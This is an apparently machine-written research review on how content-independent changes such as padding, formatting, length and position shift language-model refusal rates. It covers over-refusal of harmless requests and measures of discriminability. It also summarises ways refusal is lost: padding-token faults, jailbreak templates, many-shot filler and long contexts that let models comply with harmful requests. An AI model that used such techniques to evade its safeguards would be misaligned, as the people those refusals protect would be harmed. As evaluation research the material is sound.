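# How formatting, padding, length and position change whether language models refuse

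## Refusal rates and changes that leave the request unchanged

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the public versions that answer requests in conversation. These models usually decline to help with a fraud or a weapon and reply with an apology or an explanation instead, which researchers call a refusal. The refusal rate, the share of requests in a set that a model declines, has become a standard measure of how safely a model behaves.

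A model's refusal rate depends on how requests are presented as well as on their content. If a researcher keeps a request word for word but surrounds it with filler, moves it within the prompt or asks for the answer in another format, the model may start refusing what it used to answer, or answering what it used to refuse. The effect of filler can also differ between models. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that filler increased refusals by GPT-4.1-nano and reduced them for Grok 4 Fast.

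Three competing explanations could account for why refusal rates change when the request doesn't. Long or unusual inputs may impair the model's performance in general, including its refusals. Refusal may depend on the format of the answer and on cues the model learned in training. Or the model may recognise harm as well as before, but its threshold for refusing may change. Choosing between these explanations requires care about what a refusal rate measures.

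### How models come to refuse

Language models learn to refuse through training. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *XSTest* that an early version of GPT-4 gave helpful answers even to unsafe prompts, and that OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them. Developers do this in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to produce such refusals. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones.

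*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. This description may be too simple, since it assumes that the model first recognises harm and then refuses because of it, which is part of what the three explanations dispute. A model can learn simpler rules from the same training pairs. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces refusals of harmless requests to harmless wording cues that fine-tuning ties to refusal.

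In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models to refuse, using three methods: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify the safety decision, and preference training. How the models computed refusal internally depended on the training method and the model's architecture, not only on the data. The same edit to a prompt is therefore unlikely to affect all models alike.

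*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models in ChatGPT were for years trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent, which made them brittle when a prompt obscured that intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead trained the model on the safety of the answer itself. A model trained this way may discuss a biology question in general terms and leave out the detail that would make the answer dangerous. Such a reply is hard to classify as either refusal or compliance, so a change in a recent model's refusal rate may partly be a change in how much it tells the user.

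### Two errors and the sets that measure them

A model can err by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) or by carrying out a request it was trained to refuse (harmful compliance). To measure either error, researchers need a set of requests where most people would agree on how the model should respond, and a judge (a model or rule that labels each response).

HarmBench is a widely used test set for measuring whether models comply with harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues looked for behaviours that break laws or norms and that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. They used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote candidate behaviours by hand using the summary as a guide, and removed or changed those with a common innocent purpose. Writing an encryption function, for example, is a poor test because both security software and ransomware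 use encryption. The set contains 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and 110 include an image.

Mazeika and colleagues count an attack on HarmBench as successful if the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, even if the code it wrote does not work. They chose this rule to separate a model's skill from its safety. But if a model answers with an unrelated paragraph, the attack counts as failed even though the model did not refuse. The share of failed attacks should therefore not be used as a refusal rate, especially when filler may have degraded the model's output overall.

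XSTest measures the opposite error, refusing safe requests. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound alarming, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word that can also have a violent meaning, as in killing a Python process. Others ask for definitions, or place a violent act inside a video game. For contrast, they wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. The annotators separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects and then answers anyway. With the system prompt Meta supplied (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

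Those figures are out of date. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on both sets in August 2026, counting a refusal only when two judge models agreed on it. The models refused between 0.4% (one question) and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe questions, and between 59.7% and 98.4% of 191 HarmBench requests. These models still over-refuse on harder sets of harmless requests, and on one such set, FalseReject, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

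Refusal rates are near zero on the harmless XSTest prompts and, for several models, near 100% on the harmful HarmBench prompts. For those models, an increase in refusals can be measured only on XSTest and a decrease only on HarmBench, so an experiment that uses just one set could easily miss a real effect.

The 59.7% refusal rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 counts only refusals that the model itself wrote. A separate classifier, run by the provider, stopped another 34.6% of the HarmBench requests before or during generation. Over all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's screening, the classifier stopped 794 and the model refused 790. A change to the prompt could affect either the classifier or the model. The measured refusal rate also depends on how replies are judged. When Jordan looked only for stock phrases at the start of the reply, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate over the whole screening was 32.8% instead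 of 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

### What leaves a request unchanged

A content-independent change is an edit to the input that leaves what the user asks, and its harmfulness, the same. Four kinds matter most.

- **Formatting** covers the layout of the prompt (line breaks, bullets, capital letters, spacing) and the form in which the user wants the answer, such as a letter from a list of options or JSON, a data format for programs.
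- **Padding** is added text or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) that carry nothing relevant to the request.
- **Length** is the total size of the input, whatever fills it. A relevant document lengthens a prompt as surely as random words do.
- **Position** is the place of the request within the input, for instance before or after a long text.

The effects of padding, length and position are hard to separate. Filler always adds length, and filler placed after the request also moves the request further from the point where the model begins its answer. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter has to keep the filler the same and move only the request. Isolating the effect of the filler's content requires comparing different texts of the same length in the same place.

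To test whether small edits preserve a prompt's meaning, Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogued 68 of them in eleven families and had a judge model compare prompts before and after each edit. Formatting and padding passed every time. Typos, dropped words and similar noise passed in 74% of cases. Edits that put an urgent plea or a persona before the task scored low, which Tran accepts because the judge could reasonably read them as changing the message. The padding consisted of stray quotation marks, spaces and line breaks, so its perfect score is little evidence that a prompt keeps its meaning when a hundred thousand tokens of filler are added.

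Edits that leave the request unchanged can still change a model's answers. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, ran 24 variants of each prompt through ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2, on eleven tasks such as detecting sarcasm or judging grammar. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, and specifying an output format changed at least 10% of them. Most of the changes cancelled out, so accuracy hardly moved, from 78.6% without the extra space to 78.5% or 78.4% with it.

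Changes in refusals can cancel out in the same way. Röttger and colleagues had already noticed that minimal edits could flip a model from refusal to compliance or back, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rewording produces both missed refusals and spurious ones. The refusal rate can therefore stay steady even when the model's responses to many individual requests change.

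Salinas and Morstatter also found over-refusal by accident, when they wrapped innocuous tasks in well-known jailbreak templates, which are texts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions. With two of the four templates, about 90% of ChatGPT's responses were unusable, mostly because the model gave its stock refusal. The template alone triggered these refusals. But a jailbreak template has content of its own, so it is unclear whether adding one counts as a content-independent change.

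### A prefix that adds meaning

The hardest cases are short prefixes that leave the request unchanged but add a claim about the person asking. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tests claims to a legal role, which a real user might well make. Courts and law firms often run small models on their own machines to keep case files confidential, and prompting guides advise users to state their role. The study used 1,000 harmless but alarming-sounding requests from the public OR-Bench set, with 200 in each of five categories such as violence and illegal acts. Four small open models received the requests with no prefix, with a claim to be a defence lawyer, with a claim to be legal counsel at a national supreme court, and with a jailbreak template. The table gives the share of the English requests that each model refused.

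| Model | No prefix | Lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

A polite professional introduction made three of the four models clearly more likely to refuse. It raised refusals by Gemma and Apertus more than an open attempt to switch off their restrictions did. The supreme-court prefix raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.4% to 25.1% in French but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. When the task was to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss judgments, the prefix raised Llama's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to about 69%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it.

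The request stays the same word for word, but the prefix adds information, so it is debatable whether this change is content-independent. If the models had weighed the claim as a person would, refusals should if anything have fallen, since a defence lawyer has ordinary reasons to ask about violent crime. The rise looks more like a reaction to legal vocabulary or to the hint that something serious is at stake, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

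Kucherenko and colleagues paraphrased both prefixes, matching the originals in length and style, and retested them on the category that drew the most refusals. Llama's counts barely changed (11 against 12 refusals in 200 for the lawyer prefix), and Apertus refused even more, so a quirk of one phrasing is unlikely to explain the effect. The retest cannot separate the effect of the legal claim from that of adding a sentence, because every paraphrase did both. Gemma's results help a little, since the jailbreak template also added text and did not raise that model's refusals. The study lacks a control that adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Without one, the legal prefix is a borderline example of a change that leaves the request unchanged, and its effect should not count as evidence about padding.

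### Three meanings of "both directions"

Researchers often report that a change moves refusal in both directions. This can mean any of three findings, each with different implications for the explanations.

The same change may affect different models in opposite ways. Jordan's main experiment is a clear example, though its changes were to the earlier conversation and so also carried some meaning. Each of 60 questions asked for a negative verdict on a class of real institutions. The model received the identical question either alone or after a larger, more offensive version that it had usually refused. After the more offensive version, Opus 5 fully complied 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when the question stood alone, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. (Partial answers and requests for clarification did not count as full compliance.) This result is evidence against any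 account in which the change has the same effect on all language models.

Different changes may also shift one model's refusal rate in opposite directions. When Opus 5 had first answered an innocent question on the same topic, its compliance with the identical final question dropped from 29.3% to 10.8%. When it had first refused a request on an unrelated topic, its compliance rose from 27.2% to 44.0% in a separate run. The effect of an earlier exchange therefore depends on what it contains and how it ended, even within one model.

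A single change may raise or lower a model's refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, making one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Röttger and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they ran two models with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. For Mistral's 7B model, the prompt raised full refusals of unsafe questions from 23.5% to 87.5% and of safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%. For Llama 2, full refusals rose from 97.5% to 99.5% on unsafe questions and from 14% to 38% on safe ones. The safety prompt is an instruction, so it isn't a content-independent change, but a page of filler could produce the same pattern.

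### Reluctance and discrimination

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, to refusal. A refusal rate depends both on how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability) and on how readily it refuses (response bias), and the theory measures these separately. Suppose each request produces some amount of evidence of harm inside the model, and the model refuses whenever that amount passes a threshold. Harmful requests produce more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. A change in discriminability moves the curves closer together or further apart, while a change in response bias moves the threshold.

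Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and FA (for "false alarms") the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, d′, is discriminability, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, regardless of the overall tendency to refuse. The second, c, is the criterion, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A lower c means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Rearranging the formulas gives the rates implied by any pair of values: z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c.

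Take a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones.

| Case | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Lower criterion | 2.56 | −0.5 | 96% | 22% |
| Higher criterion | 2.56 | +0.5 | 78% | 4% |
| Some discriminability lost | 1.56 | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| More discriminability lost | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

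Refusal rates on harmful requests alone are not enough to distinguish a shift in the criterion from a loss of discriminability. Suppose that filler cuts this model's refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 78%. The criterion may have risen by half a point, making the model more permissive with all requests and reducing over-refusal to 4%. Or discriminability may have fallen by a full point, in which case over-refusal has more than doubled, to 22%. Refusals of harmful requests could also rise from 90% to 96% while discriminability (d′) fell to 1, if the criterion (c) fell to about −1.28. The model would then also refuse 78% of harmless requests, but a team that tested only harmful ones would record an improvement.

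Röttger and colleagues' figures for full refusals show how much the second set adds. For Llama 2, the safety prompt barely changed d′ (about 3.0 without it and 2.9 with it) but lowered c from about −0.4 to −1.1, so the model became more inclined to refuse without getting better at telling the questions apart. For Mistral's model, c fell much further, from about 1.6 to 0.1, but d′ also rose from about 1.7 to 2.5, so the prompt seems to have helped that model tell the questions apart. The starting d′ is imprecise because it rests on only two refusals of safe questions.

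Kucherenko and colleagues tested only harmless requests, so their data cannot show whether a prefix lowered a model's criterion for refusing or its discriminability, meaning its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Under the supreme-court prefix, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.7% to 21.8%. A drop of about 0.46 in the criterion, with discriminability unchanged, would explain the rise, and Gemma would then have refused more harmful requests too. A loss of discriminability would explain the rise equally well.

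Models also rank differently when they are scored on how well they separate risky requests from benign ones rather than on how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks in matched groups of three that differed only in the biological risk of the target protein. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 best separated risky from benign targets but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The paper's index subtracts the share of benign requests refused from the share of risky requests refused. It is simpler than d′ but also corrects for a model's overall tendency to refuse.

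d′ needs a correction when a refusal rate reaches 0% or 100%, because z becomes infinite. This happens easily with XSTest and HarmBench in their present state. Gupta and Tanwisuth make the usual correction, adding half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. d′ also depends on the requests used, and any model will have a higher d′ if the harmful ones can't be mistaken for harmless ones, so comparisons hold only within one fixed set. As Gupta and Tanwisuth point out, d′ measures refusals, not recognition of harm. A model might recognize harm well but refuse erratically, which would give it a low d′.

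## The view that long or unusual inputs disrupt the whole model

A prompt with a hundred thousand tokens of filler, or with tokens in an order that no real text contains, differs greatly from a language model's training text, and the model may handle it badly in every respect. According to the disruption view, padding changes refusal for the same reason that it worsens arithmetic and tool use, so a changed refusal rate is no better evidence about safety training than an arithmetic error is.

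If the view is right, a model's refusals should start to change at about the length where its performance on harmless tasks starts to fall. A model that still works well in a long context should refuse as it did before. And no input should stop a model from refusing while leaving it able to carry out the request. It is harder to predict whether the model will refuse more or less, because a disrupted model might fail to recognize a harmful request and comply, lose track of what the user wants and decline, or produce text that neither complies nor refuses.

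### What padding does to ability

The best support for the view comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that they could still find it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces, and even when the software hid the filler from the model, leaving only a gap in the numbering of the tokens.

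One of their examples bears directly on refusal. The prompt contains x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about x3. The model calculates that x2 is 100, but three lines later it generates a statement that it has no value for x2 and cannot answer. A judge that checks for declined requests might label this reply a refusal, although safety training did not cause it.

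Commercial models varied widely in the same tests. Adding 30,000 spaces lowered Claude 3.5's MMLU score by 67.6 points and GPT-4o's by only one point, while it raised Gemini's score on a set of arithmetic problems by 6.2 points.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that length itself does not do the damage. Liu placed a four-digit code in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked small open models to find it. Qwen2.5 1.5B was 96% to 100% accurate at every length from 8,000 tokens up when the surrounding text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding sentences had the same form as the one containing the code and many gave a rival code. When Liu hid neutral filler from the model, as Du and colleagues had done, accuracy dropped by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler had not reduced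 accuracy when visible. Liu attributes the drop to gaps in the position numbering that never occur in training. If so, the hidden-filler experiment measured the effect of unusual input rather than length.

Liu's own results are consistent with some damage from padding. On MMLU questions with 4,096 tokens, the same small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with spaces. The kind of filler therefore predicts the score better than the amount does, and the disruption view is more plausible for unusual inputs than for long ones. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may lose much less accuracy.

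### Refusals and ability under the same padding

Neither study measured refusals of harmful requests. Hadeliya and colleagues measured both refusals and ability in agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and call tools such as a search engine. They used the 44 harmful tasks in the public part of AgentHarm, which cover eight categories such as fraud and disinformation, and their harmless counterparts. The tools are simulated, so the agent can do no real damage. Each task comes in four versions, and the team chose the easiest, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. The models could do these tasks without padding, so failures after padding was added probably came from the padding and not from the difficulty of the tasks.

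The team added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, articles and textbook passages on the task's general subject, or descriptions of other tasks. The team used a judge model to label refusals and a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

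| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | from about 80% to about 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | slightly lower up to 50,000 tokens, then a jump near the model's limit | 10 points lower at the longest padding |
| GPT-5 | very high throughout | stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

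Grok 4 Fast's final refusal rate is about 10% in the paper's abstract but half the starting rate, which would be about 40%, in the results section. The paper also places the start of the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate at 10,000 tokens in one passage and at 50,000 in another. The direction of each change is the same throughout.

Grok's scores on harmless and harmful tasks both dropped steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At the longest padding it refused less often but did no more harm, because it could no longer complete either kind of task. This is the clearest evidence for the disruption view. Grok would have seemed much less safe if researchers had counted only refusals, and safer if they had counted only completed harmful tasks.

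GPT-4.1-nano fits the view less well. At 200,000 tokens, its score had fallen to half its original level on harmless tasks and to about a third on harmful ones. If the new refusals were really failures to do the task, both scores should have fallen by the same factor. Genuine refusals would account for roughly the extra loss. The share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse fell from 95% to about 60%, and if its performance on those also halved, about 32% of its original score would remain. This calculation is rough, because the published figures are approximate and the model may have refused some harmless tasks too, but it suggests that padding increased refusals of harmful tasks as well as reducing ability. At 800,000 tokens, refusals became rarer again, ability declined further, and the model did about equally badly on both kinds of task, as the disruption view would predict.

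Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training produced the added refusals. They suspect some other trigger, and question whether a refusal rate is a useful measure of safety while the cause of the refusals is unknown. However, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to rise at shorter paddings for financial fraud and illegal activities than for other categories, and it is not obvious why a trigger unrelated to harm would depend on the category. But fraud tasks need more steps, and performance on such tasks degraded sooner across the models, so their difficulty may have mattered more than their harmfulness.

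With padding, a larger proportion of Grok's refusals also came after it had called at least one tool, although these late refusals were still a small share of all refusals across the models. Hadeliya and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long contexts make models worse at detecting harm early. The delay could also occur because the agent starts work before it has taken in the whole task. The researchers used commercial interfaces for all four models, so they could not rule out that a provider's filter caused some of the refusals.

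### Harmless questions that models decline to answer

If padding can make a model decline for reasons unrelated to harm, it should also do so with questions that no safety policy covers. Eliav (2026) gives an example in *Prompt Design at Scale*. Eliav generated a fictional world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, put between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of its description into the prompt, and asked about single facts. Some questions contained an error. One gave the width of a star as 500 thousand kilometres, when the text said 412 thousand, and asked whether that was right. The model should reject the figure. The table shows how often each model instead declined to answer questions containing an error. A dash marks lengths that Eliav did not test because they exceeded the model's limit.

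| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

All five models refused more often near their limits than at 2,000 tokens, though the increase was not steady. Refusals reached between 79% and 90% for the two Claude models, but peaked between 15% and 36% for the other three. Only Haiku started at 0%, so the abstract's summary of a rise from 0% to between 79% and 90% near each model's limit is accurate only for Haiku.

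Safety training on harmful requests is an unlikely cause, since nothing about a fictional star is harmful. The failures also followed a pattern, as declining to answer was the only kind that grew with length. The models accepted the false figure at most 8.3% of the time in any condition, and when Eliav asked about facts that the text never stated, none of the 5,760 answers contained an invented fact. Eliav suggests that developers may have trained recent models to abstain when unsure, by penalising confident errors. Testing this would mean comparing a model with its own version from before that training, which Eliav has not done.

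Haiku began refusing well before it lost the ability to find facts. At 64,000 tokens, every model still answered at least 98% of the plain factual questions correctly in every format, yet Haiku declined 70.4% of the questions that contained a false figure. This seems to count against the disruption view, which ties refusal to ability. A defender could cite Du and colleagues, who found that a model may recite information perfectly and still fail to use it. Checking a user's figure against the text is harder than looking the figure up, and length may have impaired the harder task first.

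The format of the text also affected how often models declined. Eliav presented the same facts as bulleted lists in markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists), as the same lines without markup, as prose and as tables. At their longest inputs, Sonnet 5 and Gemini declined more often with markdown and prose than with plain lines and tables. Haiku and Qwen 27B showed the opposite pattern at shorter lengths.

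Formats also differ in length, but length does not explain these results. Prose takes about 22% more tokens than plain lines, markdown 26% and tables 37%. Tables are the longest format, yet Sonnet 5 declined less often with them than with prose or markdown. Plain lines are the shortest, yet with 128,000 tokens of context they reduced Haiku's accuracy on factual questions to 38.3%, compared with 82% to 87% for the other formats. If only the amount of text mattered, the opposite would be expected.

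Some of the refusals that Hadeliya and colleagues counted may be abstentions like these. Their judge recorded whether an agent declined a task, but this does not distinguish an agent that objects to the task from one that has lost track of it.

### How far the request is from the answer

Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding before the task reduced performance more slowly than the same amount after it, for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. They suggest that padding after the task leaves a gap between instruction and answer that models rarely encounter in training. GPT-4.1-nano's performance also depended on the padding's content. It was best with unrelated fiction, followed by articles on the subject, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Those descriptions included harmful tasks, so they weren't neutral padding. These comparisons used the score for completed harmful tasks,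 which falls both when an agent refuses and when it fails, so they don't establish that position or content changed refusals.

Position can matter in short inputs as well. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to translate texts of about 500 tokens, each made up of four harmless passages and one hateful one. They varied only the position of the hateful passage and had people check the output. The four models with stronger defences produced harmful output most often when that passage was somewhere in the middle. Llama 3 translated it in 80% of cases at its worst position. The other two, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced less harmful output when the passage was in the middle, because they left it out of the translation without refusing.

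Both results are consistent with a single weakness, poor attention to the middle of a text. This weakness makes a model that usually refuses fail to refuse in some cases, and makes a model that usually complies omit text, which looks like better behaviour if one counts only harmful output. The study supports the disruption view here by showing how one general fault could push a safety score in opposite directions. Length mattered less in the same setting. When Chu and colleagues lengthened the text by repeating a hateful passage, harmful output barely changed for four of the models, but it rose by up to 7.8 points for Llama 2 and 21.1 points for Llama 3 as the text approached the maximum length.

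More recent evidence also suggests that distance matters. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested agents that take images as well as text. The agents refused less often as the results of tool calls accumulated after an unsafe request. Repeating the original request and image at the end made them refuse more often. Since the repetition makes the input longer, total length cannot have been the whole cause. However, seeing the request twice may make a model more cautious in any context.

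Many recent models refuse a plainly stated harmful request even when it lies deep inside a long text. As a control for another experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 harmful requests word for word at random points in the text of books and ended with a neutral question. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% without the books, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2 and two Claude models stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, falling to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

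In this study, a safe response is anything short of full compliance, including a reply from a model that overlooked the request. As the text grew to 64,000 tokens, the accuracy of GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 95% to 75% when harmless requests replaced the harmful ones, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 100% to 99%. The model may have kept refusing even as its ability declined, but a model that fails to handle a quarter of harmless requests may also fail to handle some harmful ones, and those failures would count as safe.

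The result for Gemini 3 Flash does not have this ambiguity. The model complied fully in 45% of cases, which required finding the request among 64,000 tokens and carrying it out. It refused less often but was still capable enough to do what the request asked.

### Refusal lost, ability kept

A software fault produces an even larger loss of refusal with far less text. When a program runs several prompts through a model at once, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and marks them for the model to ignore. Programmers often get this step wrong, so the model processes the padding as part of the prompt. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fault in ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 128 padding tokens before the prompt. That is no more than a paragraph's worth of text, so any effect must come from the strangeness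 of the input, not its length.

Several older or smaller models broke down completely. When asked whether it was human, Llama 2 7B gave a sensible answer with up to four padding tokens, an empty reply with eight, and strings of unrelated words with 16 or more. The two Gemma models maintained the quality of their answers at every amount of padding, and their internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing its answer) changed little.

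Himelstein and colleagues report compliance with harmful requests for only one of the ten models, Llama 3.1 8B. On 200 requests from HarmBench, it mostly refused with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it gave harmful responses to 77.5% of them. Llama 3.1 was not among the models whose answers degraded badly, and the classifier that judged its responses would be unlikely to label a string of unrelated words as harmful. The padding thus removed most refusals from a model that could still carry out the requests, which would not happen if padding disrupted the whole model. Gemma's stable answers suggest that its refusals were also stable, but the study provides no direct evidence of this.

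Other unusual inputs have a similarly selective effect. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found that encoding the same text in certain unusual ways weakens the internal signal for refusal more than it weakens information about the topic. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that in long prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, harmless or meaningless filler can lower refusal as much as harmful examples do.

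Long conversations can also make models break one kind of instruction while they keep following another. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models work through a software fault while following eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as quoting an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The prompt also contained about 10,000 tokens describing tools the models did not need. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn of the conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but it quoted the incident number every time. Since it still followed that rule in the replies where it used bullet points, the model was not generally confused.

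For two other models, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length, and attributed 62% to 100% of the damage to the original descriptions' content. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length.

The comparison with refusal is loose, though, because these were arbitrary rules from a file in the conversation, whereas developers train refusal into the model. There is also a simpler reason why requirements might last longer than prohibitions. The model can copy a required phrase from its earlier replies, but a prohibition leaves nothing to copy.

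### Opposite directions and stable models

If the disruption view is right, a model that copes with long inputs should keep refusing harmful requests too. DeepSeek-V3.1 supports the view, since it lost only ten points on harmless tasks and its refusals changed little until the padding approached its limit. GPT-5's steady refusals would also support it if the model's performance on harmless tasks had held up, but Hadeliya and colleagues did not test that with more than 10,000 tokens of padding. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3 Flash count against the view, because they refused less but could still carry out harmful requests.

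The view has more trouble explaining why refusal rates move in opposite directions in different models. A defender could suppose that padding weakens the request's influence on the answer, so that refusal rates drift towards some middle value from above or below. GPT-4.1-nano's rise from 5% to nearly 40% would fit this idea. The paper is inconsistent about Grok 4 Fast, whose rate fell from 80% to about 40% according to the results section but to 10% according to the abstract. A fall to 40% would fit too. If the rate fell to 10%, the two models' rates crossed, and drift towards a common value cannot explain both changes. Drift would also have to lower d′, with refusals of harmless tasks moving towards the same value.

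Grok's results also pose a difficulty for this view. Its refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens of padding, but its performance on harmless tasks did not degrade strongly until after 50,000.

Perhaps refusal is more fragile than other abilities and fails first as inputs become less familiar. That would explain why Grok, and Llama 3.1 8B with 128 padding tokens, refused less often. But if refusal is fragile, padding should make it rarer, and GPT-4.1-nano refused more often with padding. The view can explain both results only with an additional assumption about what each model does when a request becomes unclear. One model might decline by default, as Haiku did with harmless questions about a fictional world, and another might attempt the task. Whether refusals rose or fell would then depend on the default behavior each model learned in training, and disruption would explain only why the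 model fell back on it.

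## The view that refusal responds to answer format and learned cues

The learned-cue view gives training a larger role than the disruption view does. Developers use a limited set of harmful examples to teach a model to refuse. Besides being harmful, these examples share certain words and a certain layout, and they usually ask for a free-text answer. A model that learns to refuse whenever those features appear will score well in training, even if it has learned little about harm. Its refusals then change when someone changes the features, even if the request is just as harmful.

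Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, state the view most fully. They divide a prompt into its intent, which determines whether the request is harmful, and "shortcuts", which merely accompany harmful requests in the training data. Some shortcuts are features of the format, especially the chat template (the markers that a program puts around each message to show who is speaking). Others are alarming words such as "exploit", which also occur in harmless questions about computer security. Intent depends on the whole request and its context, so it is much harder to learn than a template or a keyword. Once a model gets a nearly perfect training score by relying on shortcuts, further training teaches it little about intent.

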